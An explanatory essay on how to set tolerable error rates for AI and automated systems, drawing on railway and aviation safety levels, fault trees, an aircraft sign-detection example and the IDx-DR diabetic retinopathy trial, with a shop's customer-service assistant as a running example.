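Others think regulators should give more weight to the averages. After the IIHS study, Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said that people should judge these vehicles on data from millions of miles and not overreact to one viral video or isolated incident, Smart Cities Dive reported. Adkins said this months before the ban, and the construction-zone incidents were repeated rather than isolated. Still, if Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, sending their passengers back to human drivers will cause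 some crashes, though nobody can say how many because there is no freeway comparison.

An organisation can set a hard limit on such failures, like the shop's rule that a single leak of personal data triggers a response. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between prescriptive requirements for a vehicle's behaviour and risk assessments that weigh how likely and how severe its failures are. Risk assessments suit decisions that balance safety against cost, while a hard limit excludes one kind of failure from that trade-off.

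A shop that sets such a limit commits to acting on every leak, however few errors of other kinds the assistant has made that month. It should still expect some leaks. If the chance of a leak is one in a million per case, an assistant that handles 100,000 cases a month will leak data about 1.2 times a year on average.

Hard limits make the most sense for failures that nobody can undo, that hurt people outside the transaction, or that probably have a cause that will produce more of them. But under a hard limit, even a failure that happens once in 100,000 cases would trigger the shop's response about once a month, and if the shop put every ten-cent refund error under one, it would constantly be dealing with emergencies. Staff would soon ignore the rule or find reasons to classify the errors as something else.

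The response can also be limited. California banned Waymo from freeways but left it operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. After a leak, the shop could cut off the assistant's access to customer records but let it keep answering questions about opening hours.

### A ceiling on harm

A ceiling on harm is the most harm that anyone who might get hurt should have to accept. Littlewood writes that for critical systems, this limit depends on what risk society finds acceptable, usually as judged by regulators, and involves an analysis of benefits and costs. Engineers then have to build a system that meets the limit and show that it does.

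The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood gives a requirement of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. These rates aren't directly comparable because one is per demand and the other is per hour. A protection system needed once a year that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years, while flight-control software has to work throughout every flight.

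The tolerable failure rate can't be zero. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that an automated car carries some risk even when it behaves as specified, because it drives in open traffic.

Suppose the shop's managers decide to allow at most 100 serious errors a month. With 100,000 cases a month, that gives the 0.1% limit. If the number of cases doubles, the limit falls to 0.05%, whereas a fixed percentage would let the number of harmed customers double. Unlike the break-even rate, a monthly ceiling on errors also doesn't change when the assistant becomes cheaper to run.

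A badly chosen ceiling on errors can do harm. If staff make 150 serious errors a month, a ceiling of 100 would rule out an assistant that makes 120, and customers would still face 150. Managers should therefore check the existing system's error rate before setting the ceiling. They also have to decide how much of the ceiling the assistant itself may use, which depends on the other safeguards around it.

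A limit on risk gives operators no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it, so safety engineers often add a second principle, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Nobody may run a system that exceeds the limit, whatever its benefits. An operator who meets the limit must still take every precaution whose cost isn't out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

Suppose 20,000 of the shop's cases are refunds. The assistant gets 6% of those wrong and 1% of the other 80,000, which makes 1,200 + 800 = 2,000 errors, equal to its budget. If staff handled all the refunds and got 1% wrong, there would be 1,000 fewer errors. The extra handling would cost 20,000 × $4.50 = $90,000 a month, or $90 for each error prevented, which is less than the $300 an error costs. Under ALARP the shop has to make this change even though the assistant is within its budget. The overall error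 rate would fall to 1%, the same as if staff handled everything, at a little over half the total cost of having them do so.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") differs from Google's practice, in which a team that comfortably exceeds its reliability target can use the remaining error budget to release features faster. Google's practice is sensible for failures such as slow pages and missing profile pictures. ALARP is the better rule for errors that take people's money or injure them, because an unspent error budget doesn't justify harm that the operator could prevent at little expense.

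### Tables of risk classes

Working out a separate limit for every system takes time and invites bargaining, so some industries sort systems into classes and publish a limit for each class. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), of the train manufacturer Alstom, reproduce the railway limits in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. For the strictest safety integrity level, the tolerable rate for each function is between one hazard per billion hours and one per 100 million hours. For the least strict, it is between one per million hours and one per 100,000 hours. On the Copenhagen Metro, the equipment that prevents trains from taking conflicting routes belongs to the strictest level, and door control is one level below.

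Dividing services into classes also saves money. Google offers Bigtable, its large data-storage system, at more than one level of reliability. It runs separate groups of machines for services that need fast answers and for those that process data in bulk. The bulk groups can cost as little as 10–50% of what the fast ones cost.

A limit from one field is hard to apply to a model in another. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of what railways require. But accuracy is measured per decision, while the railway limits are per hour. A camera system that checked the track once a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. It would be acceptable only if almost none of those errors could lead to a hazard.

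Bajaj proposes a table of failure limits for language model applications. Each limit is a number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity from 3 for a critical failure to 0.5 for a low-severity one.

| Class | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filings |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer-service chatbots, product recommendations |
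| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes, research assistants |

Bajaj argues that an organisation's legal, compliance, product and engineering staff should assign the class together, before the organisation picks a model. This is good advice whatever the numbers are, because it stops a team from choosing a class to fit a model it has already picked.

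The numbers themselves fit the shop less well. Its assistant, as a customer-facing system handling 100,000 cases, would be allowed 500 weighted failures a month. If it used its whole budget of 2,000 errors, with the 100 serious ones classed as critical and the other 1,900 as low, its weighted total would be 300 + 950 = 1,250, two and a half times the limit. The shop's staff, who make 1,000 errors a month, would just meet the limit if every error were low and would exceed it if even one were worse.

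The result also depends on what counts as a request. If the shop counts each customer message as a request and an average case contains five, the allowance rises to 2,500, and the same assistant has used only half of it.

For decisions with serious consequences, the table may be too lenient. A hospital that made 100,000 triage decisions a month could have 33 critical failures and stay within the strictest limit. Credit decisions and medical triage share that limit, although an untreated heart attack is a much more serious harm than a wrongly refused loan.

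Bajaj says the classes are calibrated to regulation, and describes a 0.1% rate of undetected failures as consistent with the Basel banking rules and the British financial regulator's threshold for customer harm. But Bajaj quotes no clause or figure from either, and the reference for the Basel rules leads to a different law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The strictest class is also meant to match the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, but that law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no general failure rate. The justification also concerns undetected failures, while the formula counts observed ones. Without better support, the four limits are best read as one researcher's judgement.

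The worked example contains an arithmetic error. A lender's credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high one, which makes 3 + 2 = 5 weighted failures. Bajaj reports that it has used 50% of its budget and gives it the status "WARNING". The formula gives a different result:

- weighted failures per 1,000 requests = 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05
- share of the budget used = 0.05 ÷ 1 = 5%

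Bajaj's scale labels anything under 50% "HEALTHY" and starts "WARNING" at 80%. With the corrected figure, the two bad failures do not stand out despite their severity weights, contrary to what the example is meant to show. The lender would reach "WARNING" only after 27 critical failures in a month, so if a single one should prompt an immediate response, critical failures need a hard limit.

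## Deriving a model's requirement from a safety target

The shop's ceiling of 100 serious errors a month limits the harm to customers, but engineers can't work out from it alone how reliable the assistant has to be, because other safeguards may stop some of its errors before they reach anyone, and several kinds of serious error count toward the same ceiling. Engineers who design protective systems start from the harm and work down to a failure rate for each part.

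### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual steps. Engineers identify the hazards, judge how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, choose safeguards, and write a safety requirement for each safeguard.

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant would overflow once a year if nothing intervened, and an overflow could kill someone. The company will accept one overflow in 2,000 years. An alarm tells an operator to close the valve, and this works nine times out of ten, so an automatic shutdown has to act about once in ten years.

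- tolerable failure probability = tolerable accident rate ÷ rate of demands = (1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 in 200

Without the alarm, the shutdown would have to act every year and could fail only one time in 2,000. The requirement on one part therefore depends on the other parts of the system.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the bands:

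| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The shutdown needs SIL 2 with the alarm and SIL 3 without it. Each higher level also requires stricter rules for design and review, and much longer testing.

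The demand column applies to systems that act no more than about once a year, and the hourly column to those that act more often or continuously. The columns roughly agree for a system that acts once a year. If it fails one time in 100, it causes about one accident per million hours, and both figures lie on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The columns differ for a busy system such as the shop's assistant, to which the hourly column applies. The shop's limit of 0.1% would count as SIL 2 in the demand column, but 100 serious errors a month is one every seven hours, about 14,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

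Aviation pairs severity with probability directly. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, uses these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
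| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers call such a limit a quantitative safety objective. Meeting it isn't always enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is. Under the guidance, calculated probabilities supplement engineering judgement and aren't required for minor failures.

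### Dividing the target among the parts

Engineers often draw a fault tree to divide a safety target among the parts of a system. They put the unwanted event at the top, its possible causes below it, and the causes of those causes below them. If any one cause is enough to produce the event, the event's probability is roughly the sum of the causes' probabilities, provided they are small. If several causes must occur together, their probabilities are multiplied, provided that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

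In the shop's tree, any one of the three kinds of serious error is enough on its own, so their shares must add up to the ceiling. The shop might allow 40 wrong payments a month, 30 order changes without consent and 30 skipped identity checks. Managers could also choose a different split. If wrong payments cost customers the most, they would probably allow 10 of those and 45 of each of the others.

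The National Academies describe a similar choice for learned components, in which designers weigh the cost of collecting more training data against the remaining error rate and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. Setting an accuracy target is therefore partly a decision about how to design the rest of the system.

### An aircraft braking alert, step by step

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the method to the error rate of a neural network. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, adapts an emergency braking system from an earlier safety assessment. A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead while the pilots taxi, and the network detects "No Entry" signs. If the aircraft approaches a restricted area, the system warns the crew. It can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning.

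The pilots are the main safeguard, since they watch for the signs themselves, and the alert helps if something distracts them. A failed alert therefore counts as minor, which sets the objective at 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors, so this calculation accounts for the pilots only through the severity class.

An average flight in the example lasts four hours, so the objective is about 4 in 1,000 per flight. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, 4 in 10,000, to the learned component, which consists of the network and the ordinary code that prepares its images and counts its detections. The aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure, and the component can fail to recognise a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

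The next step is to work out how many chances the network gets to detect a sign. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design uses 12 images in that window, so the network has to process roughly ten images per second.

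The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives:

- probability of failing to confirm the sign = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the target.

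Pai then asks how many test images it takes to measure the miss rate closely enough. The allowed measurement error, ε, is half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, or 0.012. The accepted chance of a larger error, δ, is 1 in 1,000.

- test images = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × ε²) = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

If the network misses the sign in 10% of that many images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. At 11.2%, the formula still gives only half the permitted failures. This sample size holds for any distribution of the data, and Pai notes that other methods could reduce it. A normal approximation, for example, gives about 6,800. Both numbers assume independent images, so a tester can't collect them by cutting a few hundred taxi runs into frames.

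The result also depends on the rule for confirming a sign. By the same formula, requiring 5 detections would permit a miss rate of about 0.17, and requiring 7 would permit about 0.08. The looser rule seems to make the network's requirement easier to meet, but it also makes false alerts more likely. Pai leaves false alerts for later work and concedes that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. The earlier assessment used a different approximation and permitted a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections. Under the binomial formula, that combination would fail 4 times in 10,000, twice the target.

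### When the misses come together

A network that misses one image in ten satisfies a target of 2 in 10,000 only because seven independent misses in 12 images are very unlikely. Under the same formula, the permitted miss rate falls much more slowly than the target. If a failed alert counted as major and the target became 100 times stricter, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. For a target a million times stricter, matching the objective for catastrophic failures, it would still be 0.016. A network that misses the sign in one image in 60 cannot credibly support a billion-to-one safety claim, and the formula seems to allow it because it assumes that misses are independent.

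The 12 images span little more than a second. They show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, so whatever hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. The table shows four networks that each miss the sign in 10% of images overall.

| How the misses fall | Signs the component fails to confirm | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.005% | One quarter |
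| All 12 images in 1% of approaches, 9.1% of images otherwise | 1% | 50 times |
| 40% of images in poor light (a fifth of approaches), 2.5% otherwise | 3.2% | 160 times |
| All 12 images in 10% of approaches, none otherwise | 10% | 500 times |

A test that scores single images can't tell these networks apart. All four would pass the requirement of 0.1.

Pai admits that both the images and the network's answers to them break the assumption. Pai's defence is that engineers use the formula only to write the requirements, which meet the target "by construction". They must then verify every requirement, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000 for the whole component, on realistic, correlated images. Pai adds that random misses lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, and concludes that the derived requirements are the minimum.

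The instruction to verify the whole component is sound, and following it would catch the last three networks in the table. The rest of the defence is weaker, because meeting the per-image requirement guarantees the target only if misses are independent. Meeting it isn't strictly necessary either. A network that always missed the two most distant images but found the sign in the other ten would have a miss rate of 17%, well above the limit, yet the component would confirm every sign. The 0.1 limit is a reasonable goal for the people who train the network, but the decision to accept the network should be based on thousands of complete approaches, filmed in the conditions the aircraft will meet.

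### Whether software has a failure rate

Aviation normally keeps probabilities like Pai's for hardware. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve or a circuit wears out by testing many copies. Software doesn't wear out, and any fault in it will be triggered every time the same circumstances occur. The guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and engineers leave software errors out of fault trees as standard practice. Developers instead have to follow a process of specification, review and testing that becomes more rigorous as the consequences of failure get worse. According to the FAA's guidance, complexity is another reason for this approach, because nobody can exhaustively test a system with too many possible states.

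Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers have wrongly borrowed methods designed for hardware. Software failures are systematic, which means each has a definite cause that only a change to the design, documentation or something similar can remove. For example, two processes may wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Khlaaf argues that measuring such failures as if they were random is infeasible and draws attention away from the design faults that cause them. Khlaaf considers machine learning even less suited to these methods, because the models are large, complex and hard to predict, and because the whole system can cause harm even when no part has broken.

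Khlaaf objects to calculating risk from parts that supposedly fail at random, and names fault trees among the unsuitable methods. Khlaaf instead recommends risk assessments of the whole system, such as those in the American military's safety standard. These assessments still use probabilities. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model's biased text harms some groups more than others, and the likelihood of this hazard is "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

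Pai agrees that a trained network fails systematically. If its weights no longer change, it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The randomness comes from the inputs, since nobody knows which image the camera will produce next. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as follows:

- failure probability = the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong

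This quantity is the generalisation error, with each wrong answer counted as 1 and each right answer as 0. A high generalisation error means that the network performs badly on inputs outside its training data. Pai's fault tree includes this poor performance as a cause with its own probability, which departs from normal aviation practice.

Both sides are partly right about the shop's assistant. If its instructions give the wrong deadline for returns, the failure is entirely systematic, and correcting one line would remove it. But the failure also has a rate. If 0.5% of customers ask about the deadline, it causes 500 wrong cases a month. In January, when 3% ask because they want to return presents, it causes 3,000 and uses up the whole error budget, although the software hasn't changed.

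A measured error rate therefore describes the model together with the inputs it received during the measurement. Pai accepts this and makes the result conditional on a stable mix of inputs. For the same reason, Khlaaf wants developers to define a system's operating envelope before they assess its risks. The rate measures how often the shop's customers get wrong answers, but someone has to read the cases to discover that a wrong deadline caused the errors.

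A good development process can't replace the measurement either. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within a metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always find exceptions. If developers had to resolve every error they found, as is usual for software, the system would stay in development forever.

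The National Academies conclude that learned components have significant error rates by their nature, so designers have to plan for errors. They also find that current components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training favours common situations over rare ones and can't guarantee the same performance in all conditions. The report calls for verified accuracy throughout the intended conditions of use, which a single average can't show.

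The dispute matters most when someone puts a measured failure rate into a fault tree. Using the rate to describe one component in known conditions is defensible. But multiplying it by itself, as the binomial formula does for 12 images, requires evidence that the failures are independent, and systematic failures usually aren't.

### What the standards offer

No published standard yet gives a general procedure for turning a safety target into a model's error rate. The most general guidance is a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by how much they affect safety:

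| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but makes no automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop such a system, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function (B1) or not (B2) |
| C | Isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
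| D | Can't affect the safety function, because designers have separated the two |

A second scale grades the technology by how well existing safety standards can cover it. The strictest questions arise when AI at level A1 uses a technology those standards don't cover, such as a deep neural network. For these cases, the document proposes that developers choose the properties their system needs, then derive acceptance criteria for each of three stages, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues summarise as acquiring data, learning from it and generating output. The document also describes protective designs, including mechanisms that switch to another system and supervisors that keep a model's behaviour within safe limits.

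TR 5469 has no binding requirements, and Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that its picture of what AI does is too narrow. TR 5469 describes a conventional algorithm that uses knowledge held in a learned model. In adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on an F-15 fighter, a neural network helps to steer the aircraft and so directly affects safety. Ladkin argues that TR 5469 therefore does not address such controllers. He also observes that the established techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial.

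ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the whole life of an AI component in a car, with chapters on deriving its safety requirements, choosing metrics and thresholds, and combining numerical targets with other arguments. But Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's overall risk target into error rates for its parts. ISO 21448, an older standard on the limits of sensors and driving software, recommends this division but is vague about how to do it. BMW's team therefore developed its own method, which measures the uncertainties in each part and simulates dangerous situations to estimate the remaining risk.

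A more demanding successor to TR 5469, the three-part technical specification TS 22440, is in development. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, that Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Part 2 will offer guidance, according to a notice from BSI, the British standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Proposals from February, included in a list of new work from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026), would split the car standard into parts, starting with definitions and general requirements.

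Some industries are waiting. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it.

### A simple check beside the model

Designers can often avoid a very strict requirement on a model by adding a simple safeguard that doesn't learn. If harm occurs only when both the model and the safeguard fail, the model's share of the target becomes easier to meet:

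- tolerable failure rate of the model = tolerable rate of harm ÷ probability that the safeguard misses the model's failure

Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps a car in its lane. A violent turn of the wheel would be dangerous even if the driver were holding it, so the mechanism that prevents one must be built to the strictest automotive safety level. A limiter on the steering force can do this without recognising anything on the road. The learned part can then cause only gentle departures from the lane, which an attentive driver can correct. A requirement of no more than one such failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and the manufacturer can test that on the road. This approach stops working once the driver is allowed to look away, because nobody is then there to correct the gentle departures.

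The shop could add a short program that compares every refund with the order and blocks payments that exceed the purchase price or go to a different card. If the program stopped 90% of the assistant's wrong payments, the assistant could attempt 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 of them a month and stay within its allowance of 40. The limits of 30 wrong order changes and 30 skipped identity checks would stay the same, because the program only checks refunds. The shop could prevent skipped identity checks by locking order records until the customer passes.

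The 90% has to refer to the mistakes this assistant makes. The program would catch a payment to a stranger but not a full refund for shoes that the customer never sent back. If half of the assistant's 400 wrong payments were refunds for unreturned goods, at least 200 would get through. A safeguard is most valuable when it uses different information from the assistant. A second language model might notice the missing shoes, but it would approve the same mistakes as the assistant if it worked from the same faulty policy document.

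Pai's aircraft could have a similar safeguard. Suppose a conventional program compared the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport and failed to warn of a restricted area one time in 100. Fog and glare don't affect satellite signals, so the program's failures should have little to do with the camera's. The learned component could then miss 2% of signs instead of 0.02%. A network that missed 2% of signs per image would meet that limit even if all 12 images always failed together, so the safety argument would depend on independence between the camera and the satellite receiver, which is much easier to defend than independence between images.

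Several learned sensors can also check one another, but the same caution applies. Werling and colleagues consider a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, and the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the combination as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, 100 times as many. But the calculation assumes that the camera, radar and laser scanner fail independently. If heavy snow blinded two of them in one encounter in 1,000, the true failure rate would be about 90 times the estimate.

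A safeguard can also break without anyone noticing, since it isn't needed until the model fails. The FAA's guidance gives an example for catastrophic failures that require a hidden fault and one further fault. If the chance that the hidden fault is present is 1 in 1,000, the other part may fail once in a million flight hours, for a combined rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the other part fails ten times as often, the hidden fault must be ten times less likely. The FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden faults where they can, and otherwise to shorten the time a fault can stay hidden, preferably with automatic checks.

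The shop can follow the same advice by sending its refund program a deliberately wrong payment every morning. If a software update disabled the program and nobody noticed for a month, all 400 wrong payments would go out, ten times the allowance. With the daily test, about 13 would go out before someone found the fault.

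## Setting thresholds as clinical trials do

The program that checks the shop's refunds can also make the opposite mistake and block a correct payment. Suppose it stops 360 of the month's 400 wrong payments, but also 2% of the 19,600 correct ones. It then blocks 392 correct payments, more than the number of wrong ones it stops, and those customers have to wait for money the shop owes them. If the only limit were on missed errors, a program that blocked every refund would meet it.

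Medical researchers set a separate limit for each kind of mistake. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The refund program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

One example is IDx-DR, an AI program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images.

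The FDA's summary of that decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists missed cases and false alarms as separate risks. A missed case delays treatment, but the disease progresses slowly and the next screening could still find it. A false alarm sends someone to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway. The agency therefore considered missed cases the main risk. If a false alarm led straight to surgery, the agency would have had to weigh the two risks very differently.

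### The 2018 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images with another camera, and three readers at a specialist centre graded those images by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

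In the trial, which took place in ordinary clinics, the software caught 87% of cases. An almost identical version had caught 97% in a laboratory study, so the share of missed cases rose from 3% to 13%. The researchers think the likely causes are less experienced photographers, more demanding reference images and a less selective group of patients.

The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To guard against bias, the researchers fixed the software, its cut-off and the pass criteria in advance. An outside firm held the software and the results, and kept the company away from both until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results partway through. Without such rules, a developer can try several cut-offs or definitions and report the one that passes.

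### Why 87.2% was enough

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Published threshold | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software caught 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 81.8%, below the published threshold of 85%. A device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch at least 173 about one time in five, so the trial would have failed if it had needed to prove a sensitivity above 85%.

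The statistical test used lower thresholds. Its null hypotheses, the claims the trial tried to rule out, were that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance the researchers assumed when they planned the trial. To succeed, they had to reject both null hypotheses, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each. This required the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity to start above 75% and 77.5% respectively, and both did.

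The observed sensitivity was also above 85%, the figure used for comparison in the paper's abstract. But catching 161 of the 198 patients (81%) would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. Anyone who reads "threshold 85%" could easily believe the trial proved more than it did. For specificity the distinction doesn't matter, because the whole interval lies above 82.5%.

Abràmoff and colleagues say the 85% and 82.5% reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They don't derive any of the four figures from the harm that errors cause, and the minimum is lower for sensitivity, although missed cases are the worse error. The 75% minimum has some support, because a test that caught that share of cases in a clinic patients already visit could improve on existing care. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases on average,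 and fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams.

The shop should also state two figures. For example, it could require its test to rule out an error rate above 2% and plan the test for an assistant that gets 1.5% of cases wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% would then usually fail.

### Patients who get no result

IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients whose reference images the specialists could grade, or 96.1%. It rejected the other 33 patients' photographs because their quality was too poor. A developer could raise a test's sensitivity by having it reject every difficult image, so the share of patients who get a result needs to be measured separately.

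Ten of those 33 patients had the disease. If their clinics did nothing, the software would in effect catch 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinics referred all 33, they would catch 183 of 208, or 88%, but specificity would fall from the observed 89.5% to 86% because 23 people would see a specialist unnecessarily. Whether a missing result becomes a missed case or a false alarm therefore depends on the clinic. The FDA instructs clinics to retest these patients immediately or refer them.

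Another 40 patients lacked a specialist grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 76.7%, still above the 75% they had to rule out.

The shop's hand-offs work like missing results, so they need a limit of their own.

### From rates to people

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell a clinic how many people the errors will affect. That also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

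- missed cases = patients × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)
- false alarms = patients × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The trial paper gives a prevalence of 23.8% (198 of 819 is 24.2%). The table applies the trial's results to 10,000 patients at that prevalence, and to 10,000 at a clinic where 5% have the disease.

| Per 10,000 patients | 23.8% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,380 | 500 |
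| Missed cases | 305 | 64 |
| People without the disease | 7,620 | 9,500 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 709 | 884 |
| Referred patients who have the disease | 75% | 33% |
| Cleared patients who have the disease | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| All errors | 10.1% | 9.5% |

At the first clinic, three in four referred patients need the appointment. At the second, only one in three does, and a specialist there might reasonably start to distrust the referrals. The overall error rate is a poor target because it hardly changes between the two clinics. At 5% prevalence, a test that returned a negative result for everyone would be wrong for only 5% of patients, about half the error rate of IDx-DR, but it would miss every case.

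Even 23.8% is probably higher than an ordinary clinic would see. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with high blood sugar to get enough cases. Of the 500 patients they recruited without this targeting, 97 (19.4%) had the disease.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity is the same everywhere, but sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 patients whose retinopathy already threatened their sight, and 136 of the other 160, or 85%. A clinic that mostly sees early disease should therefore expect a sensitivity below 87%, though the cases the system misses will mostly be less urgent.

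### Choosing the operating point

Many diagnostic models produce a score, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which the result counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more cases and raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The operating point is the point on the curve that matches the chosen cut-off.

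The next table shows three points on an invented curve, the middle one matching IDx-DR's results. The last two columns give missed cases and false alarms per 10,000 patients.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | At 23.8% prevalence | At 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 95% | 476 missed, 381 false | 100 missed, 475 false |
| Middle | 87.2% | 90.7% | 305 missed, 709 false | 64 missed, 884 false |
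| Low | 94% | 80% | 143 missed, 1,524 false | 30 missed, 1,900 false |

To choose between the cut-offs, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Suppose the answer is 20. At 23.8% prevalence, moving from the middle cut-off to the low one finds 162 more cases and adds 815 false alarms, or 5 per extra case, so the move is worthwhile. At 5% prevalence, the same move adds 30 false alarms per extra case, so the middle cut-off is better than the low one. It is also better than the high one, because moving from the high cut-off to the middle adds about 11 false alarms per extra case.

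Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity narrow this choice. With minimums of 85% and 82.5%, only the middle cut-off qualifies, even though the low one would serve the first clinic better. This drawback of fixed thresholds is a reason to work out their consequences for the intended patients before setting them.

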